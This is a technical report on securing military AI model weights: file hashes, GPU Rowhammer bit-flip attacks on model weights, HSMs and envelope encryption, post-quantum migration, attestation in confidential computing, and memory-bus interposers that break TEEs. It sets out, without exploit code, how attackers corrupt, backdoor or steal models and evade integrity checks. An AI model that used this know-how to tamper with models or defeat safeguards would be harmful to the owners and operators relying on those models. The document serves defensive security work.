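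Another solution is fs-verity, a Linux feature that checks each small block of a file every time a program reads it from the disk. An intruder who controls the operating system can still get around this check.

If a drone in flight rejects its model, it can't fetch another copy as a server can. Its designers could store a second approved copy on board, which would take up only 10 megabytes. If that copy also fails the check, the drone should hand control back to its operator or abandon the attack, since a corrupted model might pick the wrong target.

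### One flipped bit

Once the weights are in memory, the hash of the file no longer protects them. A single wrong bit can be enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign (*s*), five for the exponent (*e*) and ten for the fraction (*f*):

*value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024)*

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 30.

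| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |
| After | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a half-precision weight of 0.5 makes it 65,536 times as large. A model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results, so this one weight can swamp the others in its sum and spread the error to later calculations. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which is too small a change to notice. An attacker has many weights to target because the highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, and nearly all the weights in a typical model are.

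The number format limits how much damage a flipped bit can do. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in large language models, the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. A drone detector that stores each weight as a one-byte whole number is less vulnerable, because one flip can move a weight by at most half of its range.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

An attacker can flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak in nearby rows, which flips some of their bits. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known of it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

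Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, also works on a graphics processor. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. The attacker shared the card with the victim, who was running one of five well-known image classifiers. Error correction, which is off by default on this card, was not in use.

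Two of the four flips they tried on the models hit the highest exponent bit, as in the example above. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This was the most damaging result from 50 attempts per model, but for one of the flips eight attempts were usually enough. The other two flips hit the fraction and had almost no effect.

Two attacks from 2026 went further on the same model of card.

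| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the attacker achieved | With error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Blocked |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Read other users' GPU memory, altered a model's code and took over the whole computer | Blocked |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Took over the whole computer | Still worked |

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes flipping bits in the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. This lets an attacker read and change other programs' memory directly. In one demonstration, the attacker altered the code that runs the model on the GPU and left the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights would not have detected the attack.

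Nvidia had advised its customers to turn on error correction. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed a way to flip thousands of times as many bits as before on four types of workstation card with GDDR6 memory. At that density, some flips are close enough together to defeat the correction.

None of these attacks worked on every GPU. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs for AI, or on newer GDDR6 cards. A large government cloud is therefore probably less exposed than a field headquarters that runs its model on a workstation. But a chip that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another, and cards that error correction protected in 2025 were vulnerable a year later. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error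 correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, so attackers may not need much expertise.

### Error correction and repeated hashing

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each small block of data and checks them at every read. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues infer that one extra byte protects each 16 bytes. The hardware repairs a single wrong bit in a block, and it can detect two wrong bits but not repair them. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit, in which case the hardware wrongly changes that fourth bit and reports success.

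GPUHammer reports that error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory, or some 3 gigabytes on this card. These losses are modest, given that error correction blocks two of the three attacks and also repairs the occasional natural error.

Even a detected error can make a system unavailable. On the A6000, two wrong bits in one block stop every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues could cause about one such stop an hour, which they estimate would put a machine in a cloud data centre out of action for around five and a half hours a day. For a targeting model, stopping is better than giving wrong answers, but the attacker has still succeeded in disrupting it.

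After detecting the error, the card also lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds before stopping them. They can use the corrupted data in that time, which is another gap between check and use. After four days of preparation, the researchers took over the host computer in less than one millisecond. That version required the computer's IOMMU, which limits the main memory a GPU can reach, to be off. Another version flipped three bits, so it triggered no stop, and it worked with the IOMMU on.

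Repeated hashing can catch changed bits that error correction misses. The server hashes the weights in memory right after loading, stores the result and compares it with a new hash at regular intervals. The hashes will differ no matter how many bits have changed. The hash can't be used to repair the changed bits, so the server has to reload the model.

| | Error-correcting memory | Repeated hashing |
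|---|---|---|
| When it checks | At every read | At set intervals |
| What it catches | One or two wrong bits in a block | Any change in the weights |
| What it misses | Some groups of three or more wrong bits | Harm done before the next check, and changes outside the weights |
| What happens next | Repairs one bit or stops the card | Reloads the model |

Checking more often catches a corrupted model sooner but takes more of the server's time. If a hash takes *h* seconds and the server repeats it every *T* seconds, it spends *h/T* of its time hashing, and a corrupted model can go on answering for up to about *T* seconds. A server that splits the work across its GPUs might hash a 140-gigabyte model in two seconds. Checking once a minute would then take about 3 per cent of its time, but analysts might get bad answers for up to a minute. A drone that needs 10 milliseconds to hash its small model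 could check every second using 1 per cent of its time. A corrupted model could still go undetected for about a second, which is a long time in the last seconds of an attack.

Repeated hashing has practical problems too. Many servers compress the weights as they load them, so the bytes in memory never match the hashes in the supplier's manifest. The server has to compute a new reference hash after compression, and a change made during compression would become part of the reference unnoticed. An intruder who can write to memory and knows the schedule could restore the genuine weights just before each check, so the checks should run at random times. They should also cover the model's code, because of attacks like GPUBreach. Even then, an intruder with full control of the computer can turn the checks off.

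A test that needs less computation is to give the running model a few pictures with known answers every minute or so. This would have caught GPUHammer almost immediately, because that attack left the model with 0.1 per cent accuracy. It would probably miss a more careful attack. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of one such attack, which planted a backdoor in a neural network by flipping one bit.

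Nvidia no longer treats error correction as sufficient. In August 2026 it advised combining error correction with the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors and reconsidering who shares each GPU, according to OSG (2026), a computing network for American researchers. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, which limits the usefulness of watching for errors.

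Sharing is the easiest of these to control, because all three attacks need the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. A classified targeting server has no reason to run programs from unknown users. A research cluster runs programs from the hundreds of people who train and test models on it, so an approved model is safer on a different machine.

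## Encryption keys and hardware security modules

Encryption stops a thief who copies a model's weights from running the model, whereas hashes and signatures can only show that someone has changed the weights. It also leaves the owner much less to guard. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, but once the owner encrypts it with AES-256, the standard symmetric cipher, the file is useless without a 256-bit key, which takes up 32 bytes.

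A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A trillion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need around 10⁴⁵ years to find the right one, so a sensible attacker looks for where the key is stored. If it is in a settings file on the same server as the model weights, encryption provides almost no protection.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. It is usually a card inside a server or a box in a rack. Other computers can send it requests to encrypt, decrypt or sign data, but it has no command for reading out a protected key.

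### A key for the key

An HSM is too slow to decrypt a large model itself. At 100 megabytes a second, a terabyte would take almost three hours. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses a data key, *k*, for the weights, *w*, and a master key, *M*, for the data key:

- *c = E(k, w)*
- *e = E(M, k)*

*E* means encryption with the key that comes first in the brackets. For the targeting model from the earlier example, it works like this:

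1. The owner's software encrypts the weights with a random data key.
2. The HSM encrypts the data key with the master key, which never leaves the HSM.
3. The software erases the plain data key and puts *c* and *e* on the storage server.
4. At start-up, the model server fetches both and sends *e* to the HSM.
5. If the request meets the owner's conditions, the HSM decrypts *e* and returns the data key over an encrypted connection.
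6. The model server decrypts the weights into its own memory and erases its copy of the data key.

The conditions might be that the request comes from the model server's account, during a restart, and no more than twice a day. The owner can also require an attestation of what the server is running. In many products, the HSM itself enforces only simple rules, such as which account may use which key, and a key-management program in front of it enforces the rest. A flaw in that program can let requests bypass the stricter conditions.

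This arrangement would have limited the damage from the tired engineer's overbroad access rule. The thief with the stolen dashboard account could still have copied the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but would have needed the HSM to decrypt the key before reading the weights.

An intruder in the control plane is harder to stop because they can issue valid certificates. The owner should therefore keep a separate list of approved servers that only the HSM's own administrators can change.

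### Quorums, rotation and destruction

An administrator who can edit that list alone is as dangerous as the intruder. HSMs can guard against this by requiring quorum approval, so that a sensitive command works only if, for example, any three of five officers approve it with their own smart cards.

Requiring all five would be stricter but impractical. If each officer is reachable 80 per cent of the time, at least three of the five will be reachable 94 per cent of the time, but all five only 33 per cent.

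The owner also needs a backup of the master key, because otherwise a broken HSM would mean losing every model that depends on it. Secret sharing splits the backup between several people. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three officers should be able to restore it. The owner picks a random slope, say 4, draws the line *y = 7 + 4x*, and gives the officers the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two officers can use their points to work out the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. One officer can't, because a single point fits lines with every possible starting value. Real systems use very large numbers, and a curve instead of a line when restoring the key should take three or more people.

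Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule. With envelope encryption, replacing the master key takes little computation because the HSM only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key. But a thief who already has the data key and a copy of the encrypted weights can still read them. Re-encrypting the whole terabyte of weights with a new data key protects later versions but not the stolen copy.

Rotation matters more for signing keys. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at the State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after the process caused a major outage. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant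 for consumer accounts, work on government ones.

Automatic rotation would have made the stolen key useless two years before the attack, provided Microsoft's systems also stopped accepting it. An armed force that signs models must also create new keys regularly and make sure every server and drone rejects signatures made with retired ones. The second task is harder because some drones will be in storage when the key changes.

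An HSM can also log each use of a key. If the model server restarts every night, the log should show one release of the data key a night. A second release at noon needs an explanation. The HSM should send its log to a separate machine, where the HSM's administrators cannot edit it.

Encryption also gives the owner a quick way to destroy a model. A deleted file can survive on backup tapes and old drives, but if the owner destroys every copy of the master key, nobody can decrypt the data key, and every encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable at once. This works only if no server still has the data key or the unencrypted weights in memory and nobody has saved either elsewhere. A mistake or a hostile administrator can destroy a model just as quickly. Requiring a quorum and a waiting period before deletion makes sense in a data centre, but a crew about to lose a vehicle needs to erase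 its keys immediately.

### Four levels of physical protection

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, including HSMs and software libraries. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST reviews the results with its Canadian partner. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes the four levels as basic security, tamper evidence, tamper resistance and highest assurance. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) gives more detail on the physical requirements for the first two levels.

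| Level | What the hardware needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and a case that hides the insides |
| 3 | A strong case, circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that detect cutting or drilling, and active defences against abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and deliberately induced faults |

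Level 2 is of little use on a captured drone, because a broken seal only reveals tampering, and the owner no longer has the drone to inspect. Level 3 is common for HSMs in data centres, where guards and cameras provide further protection.

A cryptographic module can be "FIPS validated" without meeting any physical security requirements. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library at Level 1, with physical security marked "N/A". A weapon contract therefore has to specify the validation level.

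On September 21, 2026, NIST moved all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to its historical list. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep running, but agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. He adds that old certificates weaken a defence contractor's evidence in an audit, though his employer, CIQ, sells Linux to companies with this problem.

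Replacements have been slow to arrive. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows a queue in which a laboratory pays a fee and then waits for available reviewers. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many products, released new algorithms in April 2025 and received a certificate covering them about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then have to test and ship the new version themselves.

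A certificate also covers less than many buyers assume. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) says that a certificate applies to one firmware version in one configuration and doesn't cover the module's access rules or the people and programs that use it. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the owner may have to choose between the validated version and the repaired one. The article also repeats a sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs turn FIPS mode off. That is hearsay about one company's customers, but it suggests that inspectors should check whether FIPS mode is on.

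In 2019 Yubico disclosed that self-tests required for FIPS certification had caused a flaw in its YubiKey, a small USB device that protects one person's keys much as an HSM protects an organisation's. The flaw was in the FIPS model but not the ordinary one. The standard requires a module to test itself when it powers up, and the YubiKey left some data from these tests in the memory it used for random numbers.

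Each ECDSA signature, a common type, needs a new secret random number. In the affected Yubico devices, up to 80 of that number's 256 bits were predictable in the first signatures after power-up. Someone who collected several of these signatures could calculate the private key without touching the device, so physical protection did not prevent the attack. Yubico offered replacements. Owners need to be able to replace keys and devices quickly even when nobody has broken into them.

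### Equipment for classified networks

The US military has traditionally protected classified data with Type 1 encryption equipment, which the NSA itself certifies. The NSA reviews the whole design, which may use secret algorithms, and supplies the keys through its own distribution system. Units must account for each device and report any loss. One common kind is the network encryptor, which encrypts everything leaving a classified site so that it can cross ordinary cables or satellite links. Type 1 equipment has had much closer scrutiny than a commercial HSM, but it costs more, takes longer to develop and is harder to share with allies.

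Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is the NSA's alternative. An agency combines two independent layers of commercial encryption, using NSA-listed products in a design the NSA has published. On a vehicle's computer, for example, the weights could be in an encrypted file on an encrypted disk, with a different key for each. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 10,000.

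That calculation is right only if the two layers fail independently. Hurst notes that a single program can contain several built-in copies of OpenSSL. Two products from different companies may therefore share the same code, and one flaw could compromise both.

### The move to quantum-resistant algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods behind most of today's signatures and secure connections. The best known quantum attack on AES-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. Weights encrypted with AES-256 under an AES-256 master key are therefore safe from this threat in storage. The public-key steps around them would be vulnerable, such as those used to send a model between sites or prove a server's identity to the HSM.

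The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems, which include classified networks and weapons.

| Task | Algorithm | Use in a military AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES-256 | Weights and data keys |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 | Connection between the model server and the HSM |
| Signing | ML-DSA-87 | Certificates, models and firmware |
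| Signing software and firmware only | LMS or XMSS | The first program a drone's chip checks |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Model files and logs |

The NSA (2026) announced in October that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that equipment that can't is due to be removed by 2030. Under a timeline from Stern (2026), who leads the agency's work on quantum resistance, every national security system will use these algorithms by 2031.

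On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) advised owners and suppliers to speed up the change immediately, because leading AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies have not published the discoveries.

Experts disagree about what the NSA's advisory means. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the agency asks owners to look for elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys. Both recommend moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA soon.

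The encryption on connections needs replacing first, because an enemy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If a supplier sends a new model to a military data centre over a vulnerable connection, replacing the algorithm next year won't protect the recording. The model may be obsolete by the time the enemy decrypts it, but any secret reports it was tuned on could stay sensitive for decades.

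Firmware signatures are also urgent because the algorithm that a chip's first program uses to check the next one is fixed in the hardware at the factory. A drone built today may still be flying in 2045, and if someone learns to forge that kind of signature, no software update can repair the drone. Hurst suggests that buyers ask each supplier to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify firmware. If the change requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose a different product.

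LMS and XMSS suit this task because checking their signatures requires only hashing, which a very small program can do. Signing safely is harder. An LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, and a tree 20 levels high has 1,048,576 of them. If the signer uses one of these keys for two different files, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. The HSM must therefore count every signature, and restoring an old backup would set the count back, which could cause keys to be reused.

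NIST's rules avoid this by forbidding the HSM to export the key, which rules out an ordinary backup. Variants with several linked trees would make it easier to spread signing across HSMs, but the NSA allows only single trees, according to *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*. A drone maker could instead build two public keys into each chip, one for each of two HSMs in different cities. If a fire destroyed one HSM, the other could still sign updates.

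Suitable hardware is scarce. Of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst counted in December 2026, only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and six of those were HSMs. National security systems also need the largest parameter set of each algorithm, so a buyer has to check which parameter sets a certificate covers.

Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, one of the curves in doubt. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, he reasons, a weak key in hardware is probably still safer than a strong key on a disk.

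That reasoning holds for a server in a guarded building only while P-256 remains hard to break. Extracting the key requires the chip itself, but an attack on the algorithm requires only the public key and can be done remotely. For an adversary who has captured a drone, a few tens of thousands of dollars is a small price for extracting its key, especially if the whole fleet shares it.

### Using a key without stealing it

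An intruder with a valid account can misuse an HSM without extracting a key from it or breaking its algorithm. For example, someone who takes over the model server can send the same request that the server sends at every restart, and the HSM will return the data key. The intruder can then read that model, even though the master key is still safe.

A signing key never has to leave the HSM, but an intruder who breaks into the program that submits new models for approval could still have the HSM sign an altered one. Closing the program's account stops further signatures but doesn't cancel the ones already made. The owner needs the HSM's log to find each file signed for the intruder, and then has to block that file on every device that might accept it.

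Quorum approval is a good defence for signing, since an armed force might release a new model once a month and three officers have time to compare its hash with that of the tested version. They must see the new model's hash on a separate machine, because an intruder could make the usual screen show the tested version's hash instead. Quorum approval is less practical for a model server that restarts at three in the morning, so the owner has to rely on automatic conditions, most of which an intruder who controls the approved server can satisfy.

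An HSM also cannot hold the weights and run the model itself. Its small processor and memory are designed for short calculations with keys, while a large model needs a terabyte of fast memory and many GPUs. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights to use them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then copy the weights from memory, even if the HSM keeps the master key secure.

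## Protecting a model while it runs: confidential computing and attestation

Methods for calculating on encrypted weights are far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing is instead designed to make the decrypted weights readable only inside a few chips, rather than across the whole server. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a processor whose memory is shielded from the machine's owner and operating system.

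*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes that RAND's 2024 playbook for protecting model weights recommends decrypting them only inside a verified TEE. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways of securing AI.

### What the chips encrypt

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them, and on an ordinary server it can read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP turn a virtual machine into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot access, and decrypts data only as it enters the processor. The processor also stops the hypervisor from reassigning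 the virtual machine's memory to another program. AMD's chips do this with a table that records the owner of each page of memory.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so Nvidia extends the protection to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100.

| Where the weights are | What protects them |
|---|---|
| Server's main memory | TDX or SEV-SNP encryption |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encryption, with keys for each session |
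| Links between GPUs | Encryption, on the newer B200 |
| GPU's own memory | On the H100, a block on outside access but no encryption |
| Disk and network | Nothing, unless the owner encrypts them separately |

The H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, which makes them much harder to tap than modules plugged into a motherboard. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights on the B200 stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but the paper measures speed and does not check any security property.

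### From a random number to a decryption key

Encrypted memory is little use if the owner sends the key to the wrong machine. Attestation lets the owner check a server before releasing the key. For the targeting model from earlier sections, it could work like this:

1. The model server starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the loading program but no weights or keys. The processor records a hash of that software, much as measured boot does.
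2. The owner's key service sends the virtual machine a random number, *n*, that it will never use again.
3. The virtual machine creates a key pair with public key *p* and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs the report with its attestation key. The GPU signs a report of its own.
4. The key service checks both signatures and follows the certificates behind them up to Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU.
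5. It compares the reports with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts the data key, and the key service encrypts that key with *p* and sends it.
7. The virtual machine recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

In simplified form, the processor's report is *r = n || H(p) || m || v*, where *m* is the hash of the software and *v* is the firmware version. Including *n* prevents an intruder from replaying a report from before the server was tampered with. Including *H(p)* prevents the intruder from forwarding a genuine report with a different public key and receiving the data key. A wrong *m* reveals altered software, and an old *v* reveals firmware with known flaws.

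Tying an attestation report to the right connection has proved difficult. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing it in attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to a TEE. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages.

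### Whom the owner still has to trust

If the TEE works, the owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the administrators who control it. That would help against an intruder in the control plane, like the one in the reported Cloud One breach, because the intruder could start and stop virtual machines but not read their memory.

The owner still has to trust the software inside the virtual machine. If the program that answers analysts' questions has a flaw, an intruder who exploits it is already inside the TEE.

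The chip makers are harder to avoid. Anyone who obtained Intel's or AMD's root signing key could make a fake machine look genuine. An American armed force may accept that risk from American companies more readily than its allies would. The chips themselves can also have flaws, and researchers disclosed several in AMD's during 2026:

- *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting the traffic of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections are never set up. A hostile hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.
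- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.
- *SKYFALL* describes recovering a protected virtual machine's data from traces left in the processor's cache.

All three attacks require control of the server's software but no physical access, and a TEE is meant to stop an intruder with that level of access. An owner can address many such flaws by refusing to release keys to machines with old firmware. That may not work for Milan, because someone with the chip's root secret could presumably sign a report with a false firmware version. For valuable weights, excluding that generation of processors would be safer.

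### How much it slows a language model

In the newest measurements, confidential computing reduces a model's speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Asad and Grunseid tested a server that had eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single H100 in Google's cloud. Both teams used TDX on the main processor.

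| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned software, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
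| 8 B200s | The same model and workload | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give higher figures for the H100, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the loss by the slower speed. The percentages above are the loss divided by the normal speed, the method Asad and Grunseid use. On the H100, users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

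Encryption itself takes little of the GPU's time. Most of the loss on a single B200 comes from the processor's instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer over an encrypted channel:

*extra time per step = number of instructions × 12 microseconds*

In one test, a small model needed about 185 instructions for each step of generating text. These should add about 2.2 milliseconds of delay per step, which is close to the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Standard software also made the GPU wait while each new token was sent back to the CPU, but a patch fixed that. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that patches can't remove.

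The difference between tuned and untuned software matters when GPUs are scarce. A data centre that loses 3 per cent needs about 103 GPUs to do the work of 100, but one that loses 35 per cent needs about 154. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, so a military buyer should test its own model before relying on the published ones.

Loading also takes longer. In one of the tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, the targeting model's 140 gigabytes would take 40 seconds to load instead of three, which is tolerable for a server that restarts once a night.

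### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke trusted execution environments (TEEs) with cheap circuit boards called interposers, which fit between a memory module and its slot. All traffic between the processor and that module then passes through the attacker's board.

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX (an older Intel TEE that protects one program at a time) encrypt data in memory, but the encrypted value depends only on the key, the address and the data. If the same data returns to the same address, it produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. The processor also can't detect whether a value is the latest one or an old copy. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided these weaknesses but could protect only a small amount of memory.

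KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, announced the Battering RAM attack in autumn 2025. Its interposer passes the server's start-up checks and later redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a second team's interposer, which only observes memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how that team then adapted the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an interposer that makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps reading the old data.

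| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | SGX memory, for reading and writing; it also broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server itself | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The server itself and control of its operating system | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
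| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Private memory of a TDX virtual machine; forged attestation |

DDRop is the most worrying for a military user because the attacker needs only a few minutes with the server and can do the rest through software. The attacker can read the victim's memory and then restore the original data, and the victim's attestation looks normal. TDX has a stronger mode that blocks some of this, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

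Forged attestation can do more damage than the exposure of one server. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could request the targeting model's data key from the owner's key service, using a machine in another country. The attestation report would carry a valid signature, so the service would have no basis for refusing the request. Chuang and colleagues also used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation with an unprotected GPU.

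### Intel's and AMD's reply

Both companies say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by citing a 2021 paper in which it had said so, and did not plan to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers a software fix impossible on current processors because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory.

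The reply is reasonable for a guarded government data centre, because an attacker would have to get past the guards, open the right server and control its software. The owner needs guards and vetted technicians anyway.

It is less satisfactory for a commercial cloud, where the selling point of confidential computing is that customers needn't trust the provider. The provider's technicians can open the servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer in a server during delivery. The Pentagon would still gain some protection, since probably fewer people can reach a particular rack than can reach a hypervisor over the network. But it would have to check the provider's buildings and staff as carefully as it would without TEEs.

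Guards also can't stop an attacker who forges attestation on a server bought elsewhere, so the key service has to identify the machine it is communicating with. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for the unique ID of every processor it owns. The key service would compare that ID with the one in the attestation evidence, a check that took about five milliseconds in tests. A stolen attestation key would then be useless unless it came from an approved processor. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

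An attestation reply gives the owner very little assurance at a forward base, which may have contractors, shared rooms and few guards, and which an enemy may overrun. A captured processor that was approved keeps its ID, so its certificate stays valid until the owner revokes it.

How much the enemy gets from a captured server depends on where the data key is kept. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, which soon clears the weights from its memory. The server then has to attest again to get the key. If the key service is at headquarters and the unit has reported the loss, the service can withhold the key. If the base must be able to restart its model without a link to headquarters, the key service has to be at the base too, and the enemy may capture it along with the server.

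A hostile technician could do better by fitting the interposer during routine maintenance, because headquarters would then release the key as usual. A forward base should therefore count on TEEs only against remote intruders. Its most valuable models are safer at headquarters, and it can keep a less sensitive one on site for when the link fails. Many drones and sensors can't count on TEEs even against remote intruders, because the smallest processors often lack full TEE support, as Sen and Dasgupta note.

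### A sealed box for the whole model

Gekker and colleagues rank a secure weight module eighth among their priorities. This proposed device would store a model's weights and run the model inside one sealed, tamper-resistant case, much as a hardware security module (HSM) stores and uses cryptographic keys. The encrypted weights would be loaded once, and after that the module would only receive questions and return answers.

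A trusted execution environment (TEE) shares a general-purpose server with other software and sends data across a motherboard that anyone with physical access can tap. A secure weight module would instead enclose the processor, GPUs, memory and the links between them in a single case. An attacker would have to break the case to fit an interposer, a device that intercepts data between components, and the module could erase its keys if its sensors detected the attempt.

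The narrow interface would also slow a thief who found a software flaw. If the module can send out at most 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, an intruder who replaced every answer with stolen weights would need over a year to copy 140 gigabytes. A drone's 10-megabyte detector would take about 42 minutes at the same rate, so a small model needs a much tighter limit. An attacker with an account could still train an imitation of the model on its ordinary answers.

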